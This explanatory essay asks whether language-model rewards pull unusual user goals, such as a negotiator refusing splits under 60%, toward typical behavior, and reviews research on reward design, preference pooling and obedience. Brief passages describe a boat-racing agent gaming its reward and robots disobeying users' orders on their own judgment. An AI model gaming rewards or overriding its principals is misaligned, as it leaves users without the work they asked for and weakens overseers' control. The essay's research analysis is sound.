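# Do language-model rewards pull unusual user goals toward typical behavior?

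## How a language model turns a stated goal into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and shifts toward behavior that earns higher numbers. For decades, a programmer had to write the formula for that number, or people had to grade many examples. In the early 2020s, researchers began using language models, the systems behind chatbots, to do the grading. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and the model grades the software's behavior against it. This grade is called a language-model reward. It makes training software for one person's goal take less work, which matters most when few other people share that goal.

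A user wants software to bargain over money for her. A partner proposes how to split a sum, and the software accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both sides get nothing. She wants it to refuse any split that gives her less than 60%. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used this game, known in behavioral economics as the Ultimatum Game, to train software for users with different demands. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, because any money is better than none, but real people turn down splits they find unfair. Kwon and colleagues imagined a student who holds out for 30% and a wealthier person who holds out for 60%, but they did not measure how common either demand is. The example here assumes that most people would settle for less than 60%, which seems safe because this user's rule turns down even an equal split.

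The agent is the software that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The agent observes the room's temperature and switches the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the switch at random, but over many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

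The negotiating agent's policy sets its probability of accepting each offer. During training, the agent responds to thousands of offers and receives a reward for each response, and responses that earned more become more likely. In Kwon and colleagues' version, the agent observes only the proposed split, not the user's request. If the rewards for offers between 50% and 60% are wrong, the agent has no other way to learn what she wanted.

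### Answering yes or no

The most direct way to get a reward from a language model is to ask it whether the agent did well. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, a prompt with four parts: a description of the game, text from the user, an account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether that behavior met the user's objective. A small program searched the reply for "Yes" or "No" and converted it to a reward of 1 or 0. If the program found neither, the researchers skipped that episode (one round of play).

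Only the second piece contains the user's words. These can be a description or a few labeled examples. For this game, Kwon and colleagues used examples and never named the percentage. Examples leave more for the model to infer. If a user approves of refusing 55% and accepting 65%, her examples fit a threshold of 56% as well as one of 64%, and the model has to choose between them. The instruction "refuse anything under 60%" would remove the ambiguity, but many goals have no such number. If a user asks for a "stubborn" negotiator, the model has to work out how much repetition counts as stubborn.

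Current work often breaks the single question into a rubric, a written list of criteria for a scorer (whatever model produces the judgment) to apply. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge (a general language model prompted to act as the scorer) marks each criterion true or false, and each criterion has a weight. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. The paper's agents were small language models answering medical and scientific questions, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that negotiates. If "refuses splits under 60%" has a weight of 3 and "replies courteously" has a weight of 1, an agent that curtly refuses an offer of 50% gets a reward of 0.75, and one that graciously accepts it gets 0.25. Swapping the weights reverses the two rewards.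 When a user writes only a sentence stating her goal, the person or model that drafts the rubric chooses the courtesy criterion and both weights.

### Comparing two events

A language model can also judge progress by comparing two outcomes. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short messages such as "The door opens." They showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and asked which better indicated progress, allowing "neither" as an answer. They used half a million such pairs to train a reward model, a much smaller network that scores a single message. The agent then played the game with those scores as its reward.

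Here the user states a goal in a sentence or two that is inserted into the judge's prompt, such as a request to prefer agents that maximize their gold. The reward model receives only the judge's choices, and the agent receives only the reward model's scores, so the request reaches the agent only indirectly. The judge has to put a value on every event the request leaves out. With the gold request, the resulting reward model gave high scores to messages about doors, which the request didn't mention but which may have gold behind them.

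To turn choices into scores, Klissarov and colleagues used a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(a) is the score of event a and r(b) the score of event b, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Let a be "refuses an offer of 55%" and b be "accepts an offer of 55%", with scores of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the formula gives 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. A judge whose choices follow these scores would pick the refusal about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. *RENEW* (2026), a work on learning simulated environments from preferences, uses an equivalent form of the formula written in terms of that difference.

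Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the judge's known choices. Each comparison carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked the refusal and 1.31 if it picked the acceptance, so a surprising choice moves the scores more. If the judge picks the refusal in 90 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 2.2 in favor of refusing. At 60 in 100 the gap shrinks to 0.4, and at 40 in 100 it is 0.4 in favor of accepting. An agent that learns to maximize the score will refuse in the first two cases and accept in the third. A fairly noisy judge can therefore still produce the right negotiator, as long as it picks the refusal more than half the time.

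Before training the agent, Klissarov and colleagues set all scores below a cutoff to zero to remove noise from an imperfect judge. Messages the judge scored very low therefore earned the same reward as dull ones. If a user writes "never do this", the agent earns nothing for doing it, which discourages it less than a penalty would.

### Writing reward code

The language model can write a program that scores behavior instead of judging it directly. *MLREF* (2026), a recent system of this type, instructs the model to write a reward function that will help the agent learn "the task described in text." That text is the user's own words, and the model supplies the rest of the program.

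A language model can add a lot to the stated goal when it writes a reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulator and a short task description. One of the resulting programs printed in the paper rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target position. It adds 0.5 times a term for the object's rotation to 0.3 times a term for how near the fingertips are, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty that applies when the object spins too fast. GPT-4 chose the terms, the weights and the definition of "too fast."

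Such numbers can determine whether a stated goal has any effect. Suppose the negotiator already earns its share of the money as a reward, and a language model adds a penalty of 0.2 for accepting less than 60%. Accepting an offer of 55% then brings 0.55 minus 0.2, or 0.35, while refusing brings 0, so the agent accepts. The program states the user's rule correctly, but the rule changes nothing at that offer. The penalty would have to be about 0.6 to make the agent refuse every offer below 60%. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, anticipate this problem. They tell the model roughly how large the existing task reward is, along with the user's preference, the relevant parts of the simulator's code and some advice on balancing the two rewards, but the model still has to choose the number.

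The steps after the first draft matter too. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 16 programs at a time, trained an agent on each, and fed the best one back for revision over five rounds. They chose the best using a measure of success supplied by the task designers, which a user with a private goal usually doesn't have. Qian and colleagues used no such measure and kept the candidates whose agents still completed the ordinary task. This is sensible for a kitchen robot but could backfire for the 60% negotiator. An agent that walks away from most offers earns little money, so a filter on earnings might discard exactly the candidates that obey her.

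*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead involves the user, who watches a video of the agent after each round of training and comments on it. The paper's examples show how much an ordinary request leaves unspecified. Someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet rarely says whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. A simulated four-legged robot told to "lie down" lay the wrong way up, and a sentence of feedback fixed this.

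### Default, unusual goal and pull

In the cabinet case, the user wants the gap filled with the usual choice, since almost everyone would rather the robot pulled the handle. The usual choice becomes a problem when it replaces something she did state. Identifying when that has happened requires a few definitions.

A scorer's default is the behavior it favors when no user goal is stated. When Klissarov and colleagues left out the user's goal, Llama 2's choices still trained a competent NetHack player, so it had a definite default for that game. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 which outcome players should select in simple two-player games, without naming an objective, and its answers were close to random. A default therefore depends on both the scorer and the task, and sometimes there is hardly any default. It also doesn't have to match what most people want. The judge in *Motif* tended to prefer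 longer messages, which players are unlikely to want.

A stated goal is unusual if the best behavior for it differs from the default. Suppose a judge with no instructions approves of accepting offers of 30% or more and refusing lower ones. The 60% rule is unusual for that judge because it requires refusing offers from 30% up to 60%. The two agree on all other offers.

Pull means that scoring errors fall toward the default more often than away from it. Because there are only two possible verdicts, every wrong verdict inside the conflict range matches the default, and every wrong verdict outside it goes against the default. A test that used only offers between 30% and 60% would therefore make any mistake look like pull, so the fair comparison is between error rates inside and outside the range. A judge that gets 10 of 100 offers wrong in each group is unreliable but shows no pull, while one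 that gets 25 of 100 wrong inside the range and 3 of 100 wrong outside it does show pull.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly gives an estimate of its random error. Zhang and colleagues ask five times and calculate the share of the ten possible pairs of answers that agree. Four "true" answers and one "false" give six agreeing pairs, or 60%. High agreement doesn't rule out a pull toward typical behavior. If a judge approves of taking 50% all five times, its agreement is 100%, even though every answer is wrong for this user.

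Some systematic errors don't pull toward typical behavior. When Zhang and colleagues gave their smaller judge a whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time, it answered "true" more often, whether or not "true" was correct. A judge with that bias would approve of the negotiator accepting 50%, which is typical behavior, but it would also approve of the negotiator refusing 70%, which fits neither typical behavior nor the user's goal.

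A language model can also misread a goal, which is different from pulling it toward typical behavior. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 to apply Rawlsian fairness, which favors the outcome where the worst-off player gets the most, and GPT-3's definition of the term was partly wrong. Qian and colleagues report a request that a household robot avoid a stool on its way to pick up or drop an egg. The simpler of the two kinds of reward program they tested applied the penalty only at the moment of picking up or dropping, so the robot did not avoid the stool. In both cases the model got the stated goal wrong, and there is no reason to think it substituted a more popular one. The natural remedy for such errors is a clearer definition or a better-structured program, whereas clearer wording might not be enough to counter a pull toward typical behavior.

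Last, the goal may be hard to achieve. Xie and colleagues point out that "clean up the desk" is harder to learn from than an instruction to pick up the items and put them in the drawer, though both express the same intent. Two measures help distinguish this problem from bad scoring. Labeling accuracy is the share of a scorer's judgments that match the user's true goal, and agent accuracy is the share of the trained agent's behavior that meets it. Where researchers know the true reward, they can train a second agent on it to see how much of a shortfall comes from the task. In a longer bargaining game over books, hats and balls, Kwon and colleagues' agents averaged an agent accuracy of only 0.84 even when trained on the true reward. In the Ultimatum Game, agents trained on the true reward scored 1.0, so if a negotiator trained there on a language model's verdicts takes 50%, task difficulty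 is a poor explanation.

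## Why scores can lean toward what most people want

A scorer's errors could favor typical behavior for at least three reasons. The scorer might give less weight to an unusual request, as if it were a slip or an exaggeration. Developers might have trained the scorer on the pooled choices of people who disagreed, without recording who wanted what. Those people might also have liked familiar text for its own sake. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The first rests mostly on a mathematical model, the second has a theorem behind it, and measurements on several datasets support the third.

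### Treating a request as weak evidence

A waiter who hears "no salt at all" may still bring a dish with a little salt, because many customers who say this want only less than usual. The waiter is combining the customer's words with background knowledge about customers. Statisticians call this background knowledge a prior, and Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine it with new evidence.

A scorer could read the negotiator's goal in the same way. Let t be the lowest share of the money that a user would actually accept. Suppose t is normally distributed across all users, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Suppose people also state their minimum imprecisely, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points. This user states a minimum of 60%.

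Bayes' rule multiplies two quantities for each possible t: how common that t is, and how likely someone with that t is to say 60. For normal distributions, the logarithm of the product is, apart from a constant,

−(60 − t)² / (2 × 5²) − (t − 40)² / (2 × 10²)

The first term penalizes values of t far from what she said, and the second penalizes values far from the typical minimum. The total is highest where its slope is zero, which means

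(60 − t) / 25 = (t − 40) / 100

and so t = 56. The same steps with any other numbers give a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × stated + w × typical, where w = noise² / (noise² + spread²)

The pull weight w ranges from 0, where the scorer uses only the stated goal, to 1, where it uses only the default. Here w is 25/125, or 0.2. If the noise in people's statements is 10 points instead of 5, w rises to 0.5 and the estimate drops to 50%.

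A judge working from an estimate of 56% would approve of accepting 58%, which the user ruled out. If offers are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the judge gets a fifth of them wrong, or half when the noise is 10. It makes no errors outside that range, so all its errors lean toward typical behavior.

The discounting helps most users. With a noise of 10, a scorer that uses each stated minimum unchanged has an average squared error of 100, and the weighted average halves that to 50. But only users near the middle benefit. For users whose real minimum is 60%, the average squared error rises from 100 to 125.

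How far a score leans toward typical behavior therefore depends heavily on how much noise the scorer assumes in the user's statements. It should assume less for an exact percentage than for a word like "stubborn." More evidence also reduces the lean. Four independent statements with a noise of 10 carry as much weight as one statement with a noise of 5. Pasting the same sentence into the prompt four times shouldn't add weight, since the copies aren't independent.

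This is a model of the effect, not a measurement. The numbers 40, 10 and 5 are made up, and a language model may not use anything like Bayes' rule when it reads a prompt.

Reward models do start with leanings of their own, however. Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any reward training.

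The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and leveled off about a third of the way through training. The Llama and Gemma versions became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and versions built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

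A leaning that shrinks as data accumulates behaves somewhat like a prior. But this leaning shrank with more training data, whereas the waiter's problem concerns a single request, and none of the test questions included a user's goal. The Llama and Gemma models also leaned in opposite directions, so they can't both have leaned toward what most people want. Christian, Thompson and colleagues show that scorers have inherited defaults, but leave open whether a scorer averages its default with a stated goal.

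### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose developers show many annotators two negotiators, A, who accepts an even split, and B, who refuses it, and 70% of the annotators prefer A. The reward model receives the two behaviors but no information about who is choosing. Training gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B's, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 70% preference for A when the gap is ln(0.7/0.3).

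The score would also be 0.85 if every annotator wanted A but picked B by mistake 30% of the time, so it can't distinguish a minority preference from annotator error. Splits of this size are realistic. Two people drawn at random from a 70/30 group disagree 42% of the time, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% in two well-known projects with trained annotators.

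A gap of 0.85 is modest, but training on it can exaggerate it enormously. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for chatbots, the model earns the reward model's score and pays a penalty for drifting from its starting version. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a coefficient that developers choose. The best policy under these rules gives each response a probability proportional to

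starting probability × exp(score / KL coefficient)

If A and B start out equally likely, the final odds of A to B are exp(0.85 / KL coefficient). Since exp(0.85) is about 7/3, a KL coefficient of 0.1 makes the odds about (7/3)^10, or nearly 5,000 to 1.

| KL coefficient | Odds of A to B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% |

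Only a penalty coefficient of 1 preserves the annotators' split. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority for A is enough to make the model choose A every time. An agent that only maximizes its score, as the negotiator does, also has no penalty.

The result also depends on the starting model's probabilities. With a penalty coefficient of 1 and a starting model that already produces A nine times in ten, B ends up at 4.5% instead of 30%. If the starting model produces B nine times in ten, A reaches only 21%, although most annotators prefer it. So the penalty pulls toward what the starting model already tends to produce, whether or not the majority prefers it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the minority's choice almost disappears, preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, a small chatbot-style model, its starting probabilities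 very often put nearly all the weight on one reply, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is due to differences in length, since longer replies are less probable.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, income or purpose. They prove that when there are more than two options, a reward model fitted to such data ranks them by Borda count rather than by simple majority vote. Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by their average rate of winning against the others. Training penalizes the model for giving low probability to the choices people made. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual one,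 because otherwise changing its score would lower the penalty. Options with higher average win rates therefore get higher scores.

Suppose three negotiators hold out for 30%, 45% and 60%. Of the annotators, 60% rank them in that order, and the other 40% rank the 45% negotiator first, the 60% one second and the 30% one last. The 30% negotiator is the majority's favorite and wins 60% of its comparisons. The 45% negotiator loses to it 60% of the time but always beats the 60% one, so it wins 70% on average and gets the highest score. The 60% negotiator averages 20% and comes last. A compromise that most people would not put first can therefore get the highest pooled score, and adding or removing options can change the winner.

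Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 points. But the comparisons go 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

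Pooling is harmless if hidden differences act like the same kind of random noise on every option, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving weight to strong feelings can let a small group with extreme preferences control the outcome.

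Their partial remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden disagreement. When they scored each reply by the low end of its range, one version of the method preferred the harmful reply on 13% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. For an unusual goal, the same cautious scoring could backfire, because it marks down whatever people disagree about, and they may well disagree about refusing an even split.

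These results concern scorers and chatbots. In trained agents, uniform behavior is easy to find, but its cause is harder to identify. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system trained with reinforcement learning to ask people about their preferences. The system asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. The scorer may not be the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward can by itself concentrate a policy on a few outcomes, even when other outcomes are equally good. Researchers looking for a pull toward typical behavior therefore have to check the scores as well as the finished agent.

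### A taste for familiar text

Pooling does harm because annotators want different things. Even annotators who want the same thing may share a bias toward the conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. They write the reward as

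score = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under a base model) + noise

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so the probability it assigns to a reply roughly measures how ordinary the reply is. If α is above zero, ordinary text gets a bonus unrelated to its quality.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable reply usually got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other reply than when it was one standard deviation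 less typical. Across all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

Equally correct replies can still differ in quality, however. A clear, well-organized reply may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, so some of the measured α could reflect a reasonable preference for clarity. The evidence from four other preference datasets is weaker. In these, the preferred reply was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but most of the datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the researchers couldn't apply the same control. GPT-4 labeled one of the four, which makes that dataset poor evidence about people but suggests that language models used as judges may also favor more probable replies.

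RLHF then magnifies the bonus, just as it magnifies the majority's lead. Among replies with equal true quality, the final probability is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + α / KL coefficient. If α is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.1, the power is 6. Two equally good replies that the base model would produce 60% and 40% of the time would then appear 92% and 8% of the time. This example shows the direction of the effect but doesn't forecast its size, because the HelpSteer estimate used average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

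The bonus mostly matters when other scores are close, so a clear goal should usually outweigh it. If the sentence "the agent accepts 55%" is ten times as probable as "the agent refuses 55%" and α is 0.5, acceptance gets an extra 0.5 × ln(10), or 1.15 points. An explicit 60% rule should separate the two verdicts by more than that, but a request to be "a bit firmer" might not. Familiar wording also differs from typical behavior, so an agent could refuse 55% in conventional business English and still get the bonus.

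Some sameness in language models comes from sources other than annotators' tastes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern, with lighthouses and characters named Elias, to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the people they are supposed to imitate.

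### Length, lists and jargon

Scorers have some stylistic leanings that people often don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. For each one, they had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result back to normal, so that both versions were model rewrites. Four reward models, three commercial language models acting as judges, and three people per pair chose between the versions.

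Averaged over the features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For reward models, the rate was more than 50% on vagueness and jargon but only about 15% on list formatting, because people also liked lists. The commercial judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

Small imbalances in training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models learn to use such features as shortcuts and rely on them too heavily. In the rewriting test, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on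 average) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

A request for a curt, plain-spoken negotiator may therefore be ordinary by human standards but unusual by the scorer's.

Further training on examples that penalize the exaggerated features reduced average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops on vagueness and jargon. But conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, where the correction went too far.

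The defaults also vary from one scorer to the next. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a one-word question. The models overvalued common tokens, which is consistent with favoring the familiar, but their rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. To learn what a particular scorer favors, developers can try a method from *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026). It compares versions of a language model saved at different points in training and lists, in plain words, what the reward has been encouraging. For popular open reward models, these lists accounted for more than 90% of the reward's behavior. The method works only after someone has trained a model on the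 scorer, because it needs those saved versions.

### Telling the causes apart

The explanations predict different test results. If a scorer discounts unusual requests, the offer at which it switches from favoring rejection to favoring acceptance should lie between the user's stated minimum and the typical one, and should move toward the stated minimum as the request becomes more precise. The shift should also be larger when the stated minimum is further from the typical one. With a typical minimum of 40% and a pull weight of 0.2, a stated minimum of 60% would become 56%, 80% would become 72%, and 20% would rise to 24%. A scorer that simply favors accepting offers would lower all three.

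Pooled data can also produce an in-between threshold, as the example with three negotiators showed, so the location of the flip doesn't show whether the leaning comes from pooling or from the base model. A better test is to retrain the reward model on a different mix of people. If pooling is the cause, reducing the share of annotators who prefer A from 70% to 30% should change the score gap from 0.85 in A's favor to 0.85 in B's. More comparisons from the same mix should leave that gap unchanged, but they should shrink a leaning inherited from the base model. If the reward model never receives the user's goal, rewording the goal can't change its scores.

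To test for typicality bias, the tester keeps the goal and the refusal of 55% fixed and changes the description of the agent's behavior from conventional wording to odd but equally clear wording. A scorer with this bias will give the odd version a lower score, even if everyone who labeled its training data would also have refused 55%. A bias toward length should appear when the tester pads the same description with words that add nothing.

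## Deciding whether the stated goal should override the default

All of these tests assume that a score should follow the user's words. A designer who receives the instruction "refuse anything under 60%" must first decide whether it should. The user may have typed 60 when she meant 40. She may mean it now but regret it after a week of failed deals. Or she may stand by it while her partners share the losses.

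### Reasons to follow the stated goal

She is entitled to turn the money down, and if she would rather leave with nothing than take 55%, out of pride or to build a reputation, she isn't making a mistake that software should correct. The default doesn't have the same authority, because it depends on the text and annotators behind a particular reward model, as seen in those built on Llama and Gemma. Overriding her preference therefore means applying other people's preferences instead.

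Even a default that matched what most people do would need further justification. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that facts about what people do or believe can't settle what an AI system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Their preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had few opportunities and so reconcile themselves to having less. A default learned from such people's bargains would apply their low expectations to the negotiations of someone who has decided to stop accepting less.

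Her instruction is also evidence of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares interpreting a reward to interpreting a sentence in context. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said so. Similarly, a user who names 60% probably wants something other than the usual minimum, since someone content with it has little reason to name one.

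### Reasons to keep the default

The simplest reason is a slip. The user might have mistyped the number, or she might have meant that her partner could keep up to 60%. Omissions are harder to spot, because the instruction can match what she meant for the cases she had in mind but be wrong for cases she didn't consider.

Whether these problems justify overriding her depends on what the agent is supposed to serve. Gabriel distinguishes six possibilities, which lead to different decisions when the partner offers 55%.

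| The agent serves the user's | At an offer of 55%, it should |
|---|---|
| Instructions | refuse |
| Intentions | refuse, unless "60%" was a slip |
| Revealed preferences | do what her past choices suggest |
| Informed preferences | refuse, if she would keep the rule knowing its cost |
| Interests | accept, if only money matters to her well-being |
| Values | refuse, unless refusing would wrong someone |

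Following instructions literally often goes wrong. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for, and an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly for points without finishing. Similarly, a negotiator told to "refuse anything under 60%" could comply by refusing every offer. Serving the user's intention instead avoids this problem, but Gabriel points out that an intention can itself be irrational, misinformed or harmful.

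Suppose she is misinformed about what her rule costs. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, she accepts 40% of them under the rule, at an average of 80%, so she takes home 32% of the money at stake. Accepting everything would bring her 50%. She might drop the rule on learning this, or she might keep it because she expects partners to make better offers once they know her. A designer can tell her the figures and let her choose. Gabriel adds, following the philosopher David Hume, that full information is compatible with any aim, so this check can correct mistakes about consequences without ruling out strange aims.

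Her interests support the default less than they seem to. Gabriel lists health, security and relationships among the usual components of well-being, but also autonomy and a sense of self-worth. Accepting 55% helps her financially, but refusing it may serve her autonomy and self-worth.

Harm to other people is a separate objection, and it applies even if she is sincere. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people's goals and well-being too. Gabriel favors principles that combine a user's direction with limits, such as John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

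When the negotiator refuses 55%, the partner loses 45%, but the partner had no right to a deal, and hard bargaining is an ordinary part of trade. If the sum is instead a tenant's deposit and the user is the landlord who owes it, the designer should forbid the agent from withholding money that belongs to the tenant. Lowering the user's minimum from 60% to 56% on every offer would barely help the tenant and would frustrate the user in all her legitimate deals.

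### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer an alternative to both literal obedience and the default. They treat a reward function as an observation about what its designer wants, and assume that she chose it because it works well in the situations she had in mind. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well the resulting behavior serves the true goal in those situations, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over true goals.

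Suppose the user wrote her rule for ten-dollar games, with offers spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and could have set the minimum at either 60% or 40%. The two rules differ on a fifth of the offers, so the wrong rule handles 80% of games as she wants and the right one handles all of them. With β at 10, she is exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, times as likely to write the right rule as the wrong one. If the designer initially thinks that one user in five has a minimum of 60% and the rest 40%, and she writes 60%, the probability that she means it rises from 20% to 65%. With β at 20, it rises to 93%.

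Another possible user would hold out for 60% of ten dollars but accept any share of $100,000. The stated rule works equally well for both users in ten-dollar games, so it gives no information about which of them wrote it. This adds doubt about situations the user had no reason to think about, which is different from shading 60% toward 40% on every offer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's reward covered those terrains, but the test maps also contained 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. Another robot considered many rewards consistent with the stated one and chose the route with the best worst-case score. It reliably avoided lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. Both robots did much worse when they had to rely on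 a classifier trained without lava.

This caution doesn't transfer easily to bargaining. The Lavaland robot can usually go around an unfamiliar square, but at $100,000 the negotiator has to accept or refuse, and either could be a costly mistake. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for measuring losses, and the choice of reference point changed the results in Lavaland. Refusing looks safe if the reference point is "no deal", but risky if it is the money she usually takes home. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

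The method can't recover a goal to which the prior gives no weight, and a prior built from typical users may give an unusual goal very little. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also requires a prior over true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to dealing with badly specified goals.

### When disobedience helps

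The best argument for sometimes overriding a user includes a mathematical proof. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows her own preferences and gives a robot an order at each step. The robot infers her preferences from the orders so far, and can obey or do something else. The person sometimes gives a bad order, but serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

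Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the probability-weighted average of the preferences it thinks a person might have. On average, this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it follows every order only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from orders, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

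This argument is weaker for the 60% negotiator for two reasons. The guarantee holds only on average across the people the robot's prior describes, so someone with a rare preference can still lose, just as she could when a scorer discounted stated minimums. The proof also assumes that the robot's model of human preferences is correct.

Suppose the robot's model of her preferences includes only money, and more money is always better. Then no preference in the model could make refusing 55% the best choice, so the robot must treat the order as a mistake, however often she repeats it. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot never carries out the order. If the model also includes fairness or reputation, the refusal can make sense. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included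 irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

A robot can reduce the risk by using maximum likelihood: it chooses the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, without considering how common those preferences are. In the earlier model of stated minimums, this corresponds to a pull weight of 0. Milli and colleagues show that if any robot of the type they study would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, while the theoretically best robot's actions can change.

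They also tested a trial period in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them. If the model often couldn't, the robot kept obeying. This improved results when features were missing and reduced performance only slightly otherwise. They recommend eventually aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

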